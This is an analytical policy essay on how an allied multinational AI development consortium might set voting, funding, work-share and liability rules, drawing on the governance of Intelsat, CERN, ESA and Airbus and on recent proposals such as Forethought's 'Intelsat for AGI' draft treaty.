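# Governance Rules for an Allied AI Consortium: Lessons from Intelsat, CERN, ESA and Airbus

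## What is an allied AI consortium, and why compare it with these four institutions?

An allied AI consortium is a proposed joint venture in which several democratic governments, with or without private companies, would develop the most capable AI together. The members would split the cost of computers and staff and agree on how to control the resulting AI. People who propose such ventures usually borrow rules from older institutions, including the satellite organisation Intelsat, the physics laboratory CERN, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the aircraft maker Airbus. These four can serve as templates because each had to settle how partners with unequal money and technology would share votes, contracts and inventions, and then operated under those arrangements for decades.

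The purpose of an allied AI consortium is to build AI, unlike other international bodies that people have suggested. Some want an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others want a "CERN for AI". In one version of that idea, described by the London policy institute Chatham House, the organization would concentrate on safety research and leave others to build AI systems.

### Why governments might pool their resources

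A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A developer trains one by feeding huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, while a program corrects those numbers step by step until the network performs well. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance to remove its safeguards, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Training and running a model require compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them.

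The case for pooling starts with the cost of training, which is the same whether a model serves one country or twenty. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can more or less pay for its own use. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this difference. It projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections extend past growth of 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters. The training figure leaves out staff pay, and a leading developer may need several runs in a year. The figure may also be too low. The paper notes that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had expected runs of $5–10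 billion by 2026, while its own projection for that year is $1.1 billion.

Belfield (2024) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield projects that by 2030 developers could attempt a training run with 10,000 times the computing used for OpenAI's GPT-4, in a data centre that draws as much power as a city of a million people. This would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could raise. A few companies are already spending at that level. Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimates that America's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, or about 2% of US GDP. That is more than thirty times what Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading cluster to cost in 2028. A group of allies could probably afford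 one such cluster, but keeping pace every year would be a much larger commitment.

The other reason to pool resources is access to chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In Belfield's comparison with the nuclear supply chain, each good that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A government that wants chips in bulk therefore depends on a few sellers and on the states that license their exports.

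The case for a consortium assumes that more compute will keep producing better models. Belfield accepts that the case weakens if it does not, or if better algorithms or training spread over many sites make giant data centres unnecessary. Abecassis and colleagues see encouragement for an allied project in DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. But a country that can get close cheaply also has less need of partners.

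### Who has the compute now

Abecassis and colleagues give the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Their figures come from a count by the research group Epoch AI of chip clusters known in May 2025, which covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records instead, since nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. It estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

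The American lead does not seem to be shrinking. The US accounted for 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the customs data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The most recent figure for the EU comes from Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who said in September 2026 that its share was below 5% (冯, 2026, *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*).

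Even together, the EU and other rich democracies have far less AI computing power than the US. In October 2025 the known clusters in the six other G7 countries came to 79,000 "H100 equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. That was about 7% of the American figure of 1,079,000. These counts miss most of the world's chips (Stanford HAI puts the global total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents), so the ratio is a better guide than the totals. According to Winter-Levy, all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than the single one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

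Most of this compute belongs to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. To contribute this compute to a consortium, the US government would first have to rent it, buy it or persuade its owners to take part, and those owners would want a say of their own.

### Three kinds of proposal

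In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued for an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI by securing the chip supply chain and scaling up quickly, then offers the benefits to a widening group of countries. A consortium is one way to do this. Allies could also coordinate their export controls and leave AI development to separate companies.

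Proposals for a consortium fall into three groups, according to the role they give the United States. In the first, the US leads with the largest share of the votes, but some decisions also need allied support. The appeal to Washington is that the US keeps primary control while gaining allied talent, money and goodwill. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) is a worked example, with voting rules taken from Intelsat, the satellite organisation. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

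A US-led project could also give allies no vote. They would supply sites, electricity, capital or components and receive access to the models by contract. Winter-Levy lists geography, power generation, capital markets and supply chains among the strengths that a coalition of democracies could pool, and none of these requires a joint laboratory or shared voting. This arrangement is the quickest to set up but the least secure for the allies. For example, Britain and Canada contributed to the Manhattan Project, the American-run programme that built the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off the sharing of its results.

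The remaining proposals leave out the United States. Under these, the builders would be middle powers, countries with real AI resources but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues call these countries "bridge powers" and propose that they pool their compute, researchers and data in their own partnership. Members would have models that no foreign government could withdraw. They would still depend partly on the US, since the memo assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell.

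### The four templates

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, set up and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The US, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under an interim agreement that committed them to negotiate permanent terms later. Members contributed capital and paid to use the system. In exchange, they received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to technical information. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, extended coverage to every inhabited continent in 1969 and became a private company in 2001. Its business was commercial telephone and television traffic. Armed forces set up their own classified satellites, so Intelsat could avoid handling most military secrets. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in a frontier AI model, because the same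 weights that answer a customer's question can help to plan a cyberattack. Forethought accepts that military uses will matter more in AI than they did in satellite communications, but still considers Intelsat a workable template if membership stays small.

CERN, near Geneva, provides particle accelerators that no single European country could have paid for. European governments founded it in 1954, and by mid-2025 it had 25 member states, all of them European except Israel. Member governments fund it through contributions scaled to national income. CERN does fundamental science and shares its findings openly. This suits particle physics, where results such as measurements of the Higgs boson can do little harm, but publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model could do much more. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for over a decade to design and build the Large Hadron Collider,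 CERN's main machine. Chatham House expects AI hardware to be much faster to build, because chips and servers are modular, but a new laboratory would still have to obtain scarce chips and compete with private companies for staff.

ESA develops launchers, scientific probes and Earth-observation satellites for its member states. Ten European countries signed its founding convention in 1975, merging two earlier space organisations, and membership had grown to 23 by 2025. Each member government contributes to the science programme and running costs according to its national income, and chooses which optional programmes to join and fund. ESA is a civil agency, and its convention limits it to peaceful purposes. Members of an AI consortium could include the same limit in their treaty, but they would find it harder to keep to, because a government that receives a general-purpose model can use it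 for military purposes without building anything new.

Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership of French and German manufacturers who wanted to compete with the American makers of large airliners. A Spanish company joined in 1971 and a British one in 1979. The partner companies shared the work, while their governments lent much of the money to develop new aircraft, with repayment tied to sales. At the start of the 2000s the partners merged their aircraft businesses into a single company. Its shares now trade publicly, and the French, German and Spanish states hold about a quarter of them. Each airliner costs a great deal to build, and the airline that buys one cannot copy it. An AI model's weights are expensive to produce but nearly free to copy, so a partner who receives them can also make more copies.

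The four institutions also differ in legal form. CERN and ESA are intergovernmental organisations, created by agreement between states and with their own legal personality. Intelsat became one under its permanent agreements, in force from 1973. Airbus has always operated under company law. Only Intelsat had the United States as a member, so it provides almost all the evidence these cases offer about American membership. The other three are European ventures and bear most directly on an allied project without the US.

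### What to ask of each template

An organisation can give every member one vote or use weighted voting, in which votes depend on each member's investment, usage or shares. Important decisions may need a supermajority, a required share above one half, such as two-thirds. A member that can block a decision alone has a veto, even if the rules don't explicitly grant one. For example, if a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, any member with more than a third can block it. An AI consortium would vote on budgets and sites, like its predecessors, but it would also have to vote on whether to train or release a model that might be dangerous. A rule that makes it easy for one member to block a release may make it just as easy to block a safety measure.

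A consortium could give each member a copy of the model's weights, or keep the weights in one place and offer structured access, which means letting members use the model through a controlled service. Members with only structured access depend on whoever runs the service. Having their own copies would make them independent of the other members, but each additional copy would also have to be guarded.

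Governments also join such ventures for the contracts, jobs and sites, and the way members divide these is called work-share. Under ESA's formal rule, geographic return, a country's industry should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what that country pays. Intelsat's founders set a stricter rule, under which a member could expect contracts in line with its investment only if its companies matched the competition on price and quality. The choice of rule affects how fast an AI consortium can move, because a data centre built where a treaty requires it may wait longer for power than one built where the grid has spare capacity.

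The last question is who is liable for harm. CERN's founding convention gives it the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, which Chatham House argues help to shield it from political pressure. Similar protection could make it hard for someone injured by a consortium's model to find a court that would hear the case. By contrast, a passenger hurt by a faulty Airbus airliner can sue the company as they could any other manufacturer.

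## How did Intelsat tie votes to investment, and how has that been adapted for AI?

Intelsat's founders used a single percentage, called a quota, to set what each member paid, what it owned and how many votes it had. A member with a quota of 6.1 paid 6.1% of the cost of the satellites, owned 6.1% of them and cast 6.1 votes out of 100. The rules come from two agreements dated 20 August 1964, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed the first, and the investors signed the second, the Special Agreement. Each country's investor was either the government itself or a telecommunications operator it chose. The US chose the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company set up under a 1962 act of Congress.

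### Quotas and the American majority

According to Forethought's 2025 paper, the negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. The US was the largest user, and its figure rose further because the estimates also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those from the mainland to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The annex to the Special Agreement gave the US a quota of 61.0, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2.0 each. Ten smaller European states shared the remaining 5.7. A member needed a quota of at least 1.5 for a seat on the governing committee, but smaller members could combine their quotas and send one representative.

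Forethought gives the US share as 60.1%, which looks like 61.0% with two digits swapped. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, a 1965 note in the American Journal of International Law, lists 61.0%. The difference determines whether the US was guaranteed a majority. When new countries joined, every existing quota shrank in proportion, but the agreement limited the newcomers' combined quotas to 17%, so each founder would keep at least 83% of its original quota. For the US, 83% of 61.0% is 50.6%, just over half, while 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%, which contradicts the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports.

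Quotas could also shift if members disagreed about spending. The founders budgeted $200 million for the system. If the committee asked for more, a member could decline to pay, but the others could then cover its part and take over the matching share of its quota. An AI consortium would probably run into this problem sooner than Intelsat did. Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of the leading training run to keep rising every year, so under the same clause a member with a fixed budget could lose votes with each new model.

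### Decisions that needed allied votes

The committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a simple majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary business, so the US could decide alone. However, the US could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required the largest member and others with at least 8.5 votes between them.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. They included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the price of using the system, COMSAT's fee for managing it and the quotas of new members. In 1964 the threshold was 73.5 votes. The members other than the US had only 39 votes between them, so none of these decisions could pass without the US, and the US needed 12.5 votes from its allies.

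The US had insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc. Those three countries had 8.5 votes between them. That left the US four votes short of the 12.5 it needed from other members, so at least one European member had to agree. If the Europeans voted together, they could block the decision.

But on some of the fourteen matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes if the committee had not decided within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5, so Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them. The US still needed the support of more than one ally, because even Britain, the largest, had only 8.4 votes.

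The lower threshold applied only to getting the first system into orbit. It covered the choice of satellite for basic global coverage, which the founders wanted by late 1967, and the budgets, contracts and launches for that system and for the experimental satellite planned for 1965. On other matters, such as user charges, new members' quotas and COMSAT's fee, the requirement stayed at 12.5 however long the committee argued. The US could therefore get past European opposition where delay would have hurt it most, while the Europeans kept more of a say over how the system ran afterwards.

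Europe's position was weaker than it looked, because quotas changed as countries joined while the thresholds stayed fixed. If newcomers had taken up their full 17%, Canada, Japan and Australia would have had only 7.1 votes between them, too few to get the US past even the lower threshold. But the newcomers' 17 votes would have been enough to meet the 12.5 threshold without the original European members. Allies who negotiate a blocking share in an AI consortium would need to work out how it changes as others join.

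It is hard to know how well these thresholds would have worked in a serious dispute, because the committee took most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The US may have adjusted its proposals to win the allied votes it needed, or the members may have already agreed about most things.

### Early control in exchange for later dilution

The US and its allies reached the 1964 agreements within two years of the act of Congress that created COMSAT. They moved quickly partly because they put off the hardest questions. The agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and required the US to call a conference within three months of the report. The aim was to have new rules in force by the start of 1970. The interim terms had no expiry date and would continue until new rules took effect, so any delay favoured the US.

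Forethought explains this as a trade. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later. The US cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. The telephone company AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which required more satellites and costlier ground stations. The US government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and would be easier for developing countries to use, and it got them while it still had its voting majority.

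The renegotiation began in February 1969 and took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for much of that time, recalled that the main issue was whether and how to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States" (Seavey 1985, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*). Intelsat grew from 69 to 79 members during the talks. Japan and Australia put together the compromise that broke the deadlock in 1970. Of the 79 members, 73 approved the final text and none opposed it, according to a note published by the American Presidency Project.

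The permanent treaty, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), came into force in February 1973. It set up three decision-making bodies, with an executive staff below them:

- **The Assembly of Parties** brought together the governments, which had one vote each. It considered general policy and decided on amendments to the treaty.
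- **The Meeting of Signatories** brought together the operators and governments that had invested. Forethought's table describes its votes as weighted by usage, but the treaty gives each signatory one vote.
- **The Board of Governors** ran the satellite system. It had about twenty members or somewhat more, and its votes depended on how much each signatory actually used the system.

No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess went to the other governors in equal parts. For example, if the US had been entitled to 50% of the votes on a board with 20 other governors, each of them would have gained half a percentage point. The cap applied only to votes, so a very large user could pay for a larger share of the system than it controlled.

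The US also lost its veto. The board could pass a substantive decision with the support of either at least four governors who held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the US could prevent the others from reaching two-thirds, but they could still use the second route unless at least three other governors sided with the US. COMSAT lost its position as well, though it kept a management contract for six more years before Intelsat's own director general took full charge.

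The US could have refused all this. The new treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the members, and those members had to hold at least two-thirds of the quotas. The US still held more than half of the quotas, so if it had refused, the treaty could not have taken effect and the interim rules would have continued.

Washburn's explanation was that COMSAT expected the American share of traffic to fall anyway, because use by the rest of the world was growing faster. That can't be the whole reason, since the 1964 terms guaranteed the US a majority for as long as they were in force. Washburn also thought COMSAT's managers had accepted that an organisation with so many members could not remain under American control. He was recalling these events 14 years later and defending an agreement he had negotiated, and he acknowledged that COMSAT's chairman had seemed to take the agreement as a defeat.

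In another concession that matters for AI, the US gave up its demand that Intelsat be the only international system. The permanent treaty allowed members to set up separate systems after consulting Intelsat. Intelsat could object that a rival would do it significant economic harm, but its findings were only recommendations. Regional satellite systems appeared in the 1980s, and in 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. Fibre-optic cables then took much of its telephone business. With the Cold War over, the US had less reason to support an international satellite system, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. An intergovernmental body called ITSO remained to oversee the company's public-service commitments. ITSO was still reviewing its relationship with the company in 2025 (*Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5*, 2025).

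One of the American motives for trading away later influence in Intelsat carries over well to AI, because early decisions about what goals to train into a very capable system could matter even more than the choice of satellite did. The US also expected its lead to shrink, and that motive carries over less easily, since the American share of new AI compute has recently been above its average since 2022. Forethought accepts that the US may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance is increasing.

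The allies would also have reason to be wary. A promise to renegotiate in ten years is valuable mainly to countries that are catching up. A country that is falling behind would do better to ask for permanent guarantees now, even if that means accepting a smaller share.

### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

William MacAskill, who wrote the 2025 paper with Rose Hadshar, has since turned the template into draft rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents the 2026 proposal as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. But it includes a plain-English treaty with percentages, so readers can check whether the rules would do what he wants.

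The project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill includes because they are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite making most of the chips, because MacAskill wants to leave room for China to join. Taiwan and China could buy in later, as could the EU and large companies. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. This is a stricter version of the exclusivity that the US wanted for Intelsat and eventually gave up.

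Each country's votes would depend on its ownership share in the project. The US would receive 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which includes countries outside the project that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked project members. Half of this 10% would be split equally among those countries and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to later members, including companies, but only countries could vote.

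The American share is lower than the 61% it held in 1964, and lower than the Intelsat method might produce today. If use were measured by compute rather than telephone traffic, the US would start with about 72%, based on Epoch AI's estimate. MacAskill instead picked a figure he thought Washington might accept.

The other founders would have much smaller shares than Intelsat's did, averaging less than 2% each, compared with Britain's 8.4% in 1964. Small shareholders outside the founding group might have no representation. The governing board would seat only countries with more than 1% of the investment, and the proposal has no equivalent of Intelsat's rule that small members could combine their quotas to get a seat.

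A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty lists these:

- which company or companies develop the AI
- limits on the AI's "constitution", the document that sets out how it should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to transfer intellectual property to private companies
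- whether to turn away a country or company that wants to join
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

This list is quite different from Intelsat's, which in 1964 gave the allies a say over budgets, contracts and charges. Here they would have a say over how the AI behaves and who gets it, but the US could settle the budget and the size of a training run with its simple majority. The allies would have some indirect influence on training, because the project's responsible scaling policy would also need two-thirds of the votes. Such a policy sets out the safeguards a developer must have in place before it builds or releases more capable models.

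### Who would hold two-thirds of the votes?

Whether the two-thirds rule limits the US depends on which shares count. The proposal gives votes in proportion to equity but denies them to companies, and it does not specify how to treat the shares companies own. Those shares could still count toward the total, so the rule would require two-thirds of all equity, or they could be excluded, which would raise every other shareholder's percentage.

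It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for other countries in good standing, which suggests that any part of the 10% belonging to non-members might carry no votes. The table shows how the votes would divide under four possible rules.

| Equity that counts | US | Other eight founders | All other holders |
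|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 15.0% | 33.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 16.7% | 25.6% |
| All except the 23% for later buyers | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |

If all equity counts, the nine founders together hold 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. They could pass one on their own only if nearly all of them agreed. If a founder with an average share voted no, the US would need votes from the other shareholders. This limits American power somewhat more than Intelsat's rules did, since the US would need 14.7 percentage points of support from others instead of 12.5.

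The limit disappears if the 23% isn't counted in votes. The US would then have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. This would happen if companies bought all of the later shares. It could also happen on the first day, before the project had sold any of those shares, if unsold shares don't count.

The US could reach two-thirds of the votes before companies had bought all 23 points. If the 10% carries votes, that happens once companies own 22 points. If none of the 10% does, 12 points are enough, or about half of what is for sale. Large American technology companies would be obvious buyers, so their investment could give the US government full control even though the companies themselves had no votes.

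The proposal's summary would prevent this by requiring major decisions to have the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes. With nine founders, the US would need five others to agree, whatever its share of the votes. The draft treaty leaves out the founders' requirement and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. This may well be an oversight, because Forethought's summary describes the rule as a meaningful constraint on the US, but the treaty is the document that would bind countries. Under the draft, a US with 67.5% of the votes could choose the developer, release the weights and amend the treaty on its own. Amendments to Intelsat's Special Agreement, by contrast, needed approval from two-thirds of the signatories, each counted equally.

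The treaty could restore the missing requirement or borrow Intelsat's formula. Under a fixed two-thirds threshold, a member with two-thirds of the votes can pass decisions alone. Intelsat instead required the largest member's votes plus 12.5, so the threshold rose with that member's share. With the US at 67.5%, a major decision would need 80%, so the US would still have to persuade some of its partners.

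None of these changes would let the allies overrule the US. It would have more than a third of the votes under every counting rule, and therefore a veto over all major decisions, including enforcement. The US could then block any attempt to enforce the agreement against it. MacAskill proposes physical safeguards against this, with each founder holding part of the encrypted weights and having access to kill switches in the data centres.

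The draft is also meant to be temporary, like the 1964 agreements, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. MacAskill defines AGI here as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The allies might therefore be unable to renegotiate until the US had such a system and perhaps no longer needed their money or researchers. Intelsat's members had a fixed date for renegotiation, which they used to get the 40% cap. To have a similar chance, the allies would need to hold the talks before AGI or get a cap on the American vote into the first treaty.

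## How do CERN and ESA divide control among member states?

Every member state of CERN and ESA has one vote, however much it pays, whereas Intelsat gave more votes to members that paid more. Germany, for example, has one of ESA's 23 votes, though it made 23% of the funding commitments at ESA's ministerial meeting in November 2025, according to *ESA Council meeting at Ministerial level 2025 in Bremen* (2025), an announcement by Germany's space agency, DLR. But both organisations have other rules that limit what a majority can make a large contributor pay for.

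### CERN's Council

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, gives each member state one vote in the governing Council, to which it may send up to two delegates. The Council decides ordinary business by a simple majority of the members present and voting, which is 13 if all 25 members vote.

At CERN, approving a new programme, such as a new accelerator, requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states, as does appointing or dismissing a director-general. That is 17 of 25, so any nine members can block these decisions by voting no or staying away. The budget needs only two-thirds of those voting. Admitting a new member requires unanimity, and an amendment to the convention takes effect only when every member has accepted it in writing.

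Contributions are based on each country's average net national income over three years, and the Council revises the scale every three years. Germany contributes the most, about a fifth of the budget, followed by Britain and France. The Council can lower a poorer member's contribution or limit the share that any one country pays towards a programme. A country that joins late also pays towards equipment the other members have already bought, which reduces their contributions.

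CERN's convention doesn't weight votes by contribution, even on financial matters. Every member has a seat on the Finance Committee, which examines the budget before the Council does and follows the same voting rules. Large contributors are protected instead by the rules on individual programmes. The Council can set a minimum period of participation and a spending limit for a programme, and any participating country can then veto a change to either. After the minimum period, a country can leave the programme, but it must stay in at least one of CERN's core programmes.

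That veto would be awkward for an AI consortium, because one government could stop the others from spending more on a model that needed more compute than planned. The members could avoid the veto by treating each generation of models as a new programme. Under CERN's rules, approving a new programme would take 17 votes instead of the agreement of every participant.

CERN also has associate members, which pay a reduced contribution, and observers. Neither group votes in the Council. The United States is an observer, although American laboratories helped build the Large Hadron Collider.

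### ESA's core budget

ESA's consolidated convention (2010) divides the agency's work into mandatory activities and optional programmes. All members take part in the mandatory activities, which include space science, basic technology research and studies of future projects. Each member pays for these in proportion to its national income, up to 25% of the total. Launchers and most satellites for practical uses, such as navigation and telecommunications, come under optional programmes.

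| Decision | CERN | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Majority of those voting | Majority of those voting |
| Starting a programme | Two-thirds of all members | Majority of all members |
| Annual budget | Two-thirds of those voting | Two-thirds of all members, or of the participants in an optional programme |
| Total funding for mandatory activities | No separate vote | Unanimity, for five years at a time |
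| Scale of contributions | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of all members |
| Appointing a director-general | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of all members |
| Admitting a member | Unanimity | Unanimity |
| Amending the convention | Every member must accept | Every member must accept |

The unanimous vote on total funding protects the large contributors. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Britain accounted for about 70% of the funding committed in November 2025, based on country totals in Payload's *ESA secures record funding levels at 2025 council of ministers* and European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25*. The other 18 members have enough votes to pass the general budget without them, but they can't raise the total for mandatory activities unless all five agree.

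Small members have the same veto, so one government short of money can hold down the total. In November 2025 the members agreed to raise the science budget by 3.5% a year above inflation, which ESA (2025) called a historic increase. The cost of training frontier models is rising much faster than that, so a consortium that needed unanimity for its whole budget would probably fall behind quickly.

Members of CERN and ESA can lose their vote if they don't pay their contributions. At ESA this happens when a country owes more than its contribution for the current year, while CERN allows arrears of up to two years' contributions. At either organisation, two-thirds of the members can let the country vote anyway if the cause was beyond its control. ESA also applies its arrears limit to each programme separately, so a country could lose its vote on a rocket programme and keep it on everything else.

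### How an optional programme works

ESA's optional programmes let some members go ahead with a project without making the rest pay for it. The convention sets out these steps:

1. The Council votes on whether to accept the proposal as an ESA programme. This takes a majority of all members, including those that don't intend to pay.
2. Members have three months to opt out. A country that does nothing is in.
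3. The participants write a Declaration that sets the phases, timetable, expected cost, each country's share and the first binding payment. A country that can't accept the terms drops out, and others can join later on terms agreed with the participants.
4. The participants adopt each annual budget by a two-thirds majority. To start a new phase, they need two-thirds of the participants, and those countries must also provide two-thirds of the money.
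5. If the cost rises more than 20% above the agreed total, any participant can leave. It keeps the rights it has already acquired and still pays its share of contracts approved for the current phase.

The fourth step brings back some weighting by contribution, since a country that provides more than a third of the money can block a new phase. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists what each government committed at the November meeting. France is paying 53% of a €1.02 billion programme to support the Ariane 6 rocket, and Germany 40% of the European Launcher Challenge, which funds new commercial rockets. Under the convention's standard rules, each could block the next phase of its programme. France could not start one alone, because it would need seven of the other 11 participants to agree. If a country blocks a phase, those that want to continue can still agree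 on a way to do so, but they may have to replace the objector's money.

Governments committed €22.3 billion in total at the meeting, 31% more than in 2022. Ten countries put €902 million into the Launcher Challenge, about double what ESA had expected, while the exploration programme fell €797 million short of its planned €3.77 billion. Spain alone funds one group of Earth-observation projects, worth €325 million.

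ESA members can also change how much they pay without renegotiating their votes. Spain doubled its commitment between 2022 and 2025, to €1.85 billion. Britain cut its commitment by €172 million, according to European Spaceflight, and still has one vote in the Council. At Intelsat, a member that cut its payments could lose votes.

The drawback is that governments can use a joint programme to pay for national projects. In the Launcher Challenge, France put all of its €179 million into the French Maia rocket and Spain all of its €169 million into the Spanish Miura. Members of an AI consortium might likewise fund their own AI companies, and end up with several mid-sized models instead of the one frontier model they had meant to fund together.

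### What an optional training run would look like

Suppose an AI consortium has 12 members and seven of them want to spend €6 billion training a model. Their seven votes are just enough to accept the programme. If only six were willing to pay, they would need the vote of a country that wasn't contributing. At ESA, a country loses little by voting for a programme it doesn't fund, but in an AI consortium a government might refuse because it feared the model or had a competing company at home.

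The other five members opt out, and the seven write their Declaration. They could divide the work into small experiments, the main training run, safety testing and release. The first binding payment might cover only the experiments, so that governments could see the results before paying for the main run. Starting that run would require the support of five of the seven participants, together providing at least €4 billion, so a country paying €2.4 billion could block it.

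The participants would also have to decide what to do if they raised too little money. A model trained with much less compute than planned would probably be weaker, and might not be worth building if a better one was already on sale. They could agree not to start training unless they raised a minimum sum. Several ESA programmes list thresholds of 60% or 80%.

A harder problem is that the five members outside the programme would have no vote on matters that concern only that programme. This rule makes sense for a satellite, because the countries that paid for it bear most of the loss if it fails, but a dangerous AI model could harm countries that opted out. They could be sure of only the first vote, which would take place before anyone knew what the model could do.

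CERN's convention has a rule that could help. When a decision about a programme requires two-thirds of all members, it also requires two-thirds of the members taking part. If the consortium applied this rule to the release of a model, the seven participants would need eight of the 12 votes, including at least five of their own. However, the five non-participants could also vote together to block a safe and useful model to protect their own companies.

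ESA can also let a non-member take part in a single programme and vote on it, if all members agree to the cooperation. Canada takes part in some ESA programmes without being a member. An AI consortium with the same rule could bring in the US for one training run without giving it a vote on anything else.

### The "CERN for AI" proposals

Most calls for a "CERN for AI" are less detailed than this. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the lack of detail is the main reason the idea has little support. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he argues that nobody has produced a plan that addresses doubts about feasibility and gives companies and countries a reason to join.

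Brundage sketches a civilian project that would eventually become the leading AI developer. Companies and countries would first build secure chips and data centres together. They would then work on safety research and agree on a plan for training more capable systems. They would pool their resources to build AI well beyond human ability only after these steps, and then share access to it, often through weaker versions.

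The sketch leaves the voting rules open but warns of some ways they could fail. Members might settle for whatever the most reluctant of them would accept. A country or company with a secret AI project might also use its vote to slow the others down while it caught up. One such member could do this alone under a unanimity rule, but would need eight others to join it under CERN's rule for new programmes. Brundage suggests giving some decisions to randomly selected people, who would have less of a stake in the outcome.

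*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a fuller plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. This is more than governments committed to ESA for a similar period, but only about 5–6% of what Winter-Levy estimates the biggest American technology companies are spending on compute this year. The founders would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, together with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, but not the US.

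Despite its name, the proposal would depart from CERN's voting rule by basing votes partly on how much each country had invested. Each country would have one representative on a governing board, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might also have a seat, with a vote to break ties.

Petropoulos and colleagues do not say how much of the vote would depend on investment, or how large the supermajority would be. If all the countries they have in mind joined, the consortium would have 33 members. A country that paid 20% of the cost would then have 3% of the votes under CERN's rule, 20% if votes followed investment exactly, and 11.5% if half of the votes were equal and half followed investment. It could not block a two-thirds decision alone in any of these cases. The founders might therefore find the weighting easier to settle than a group that included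 the US would.

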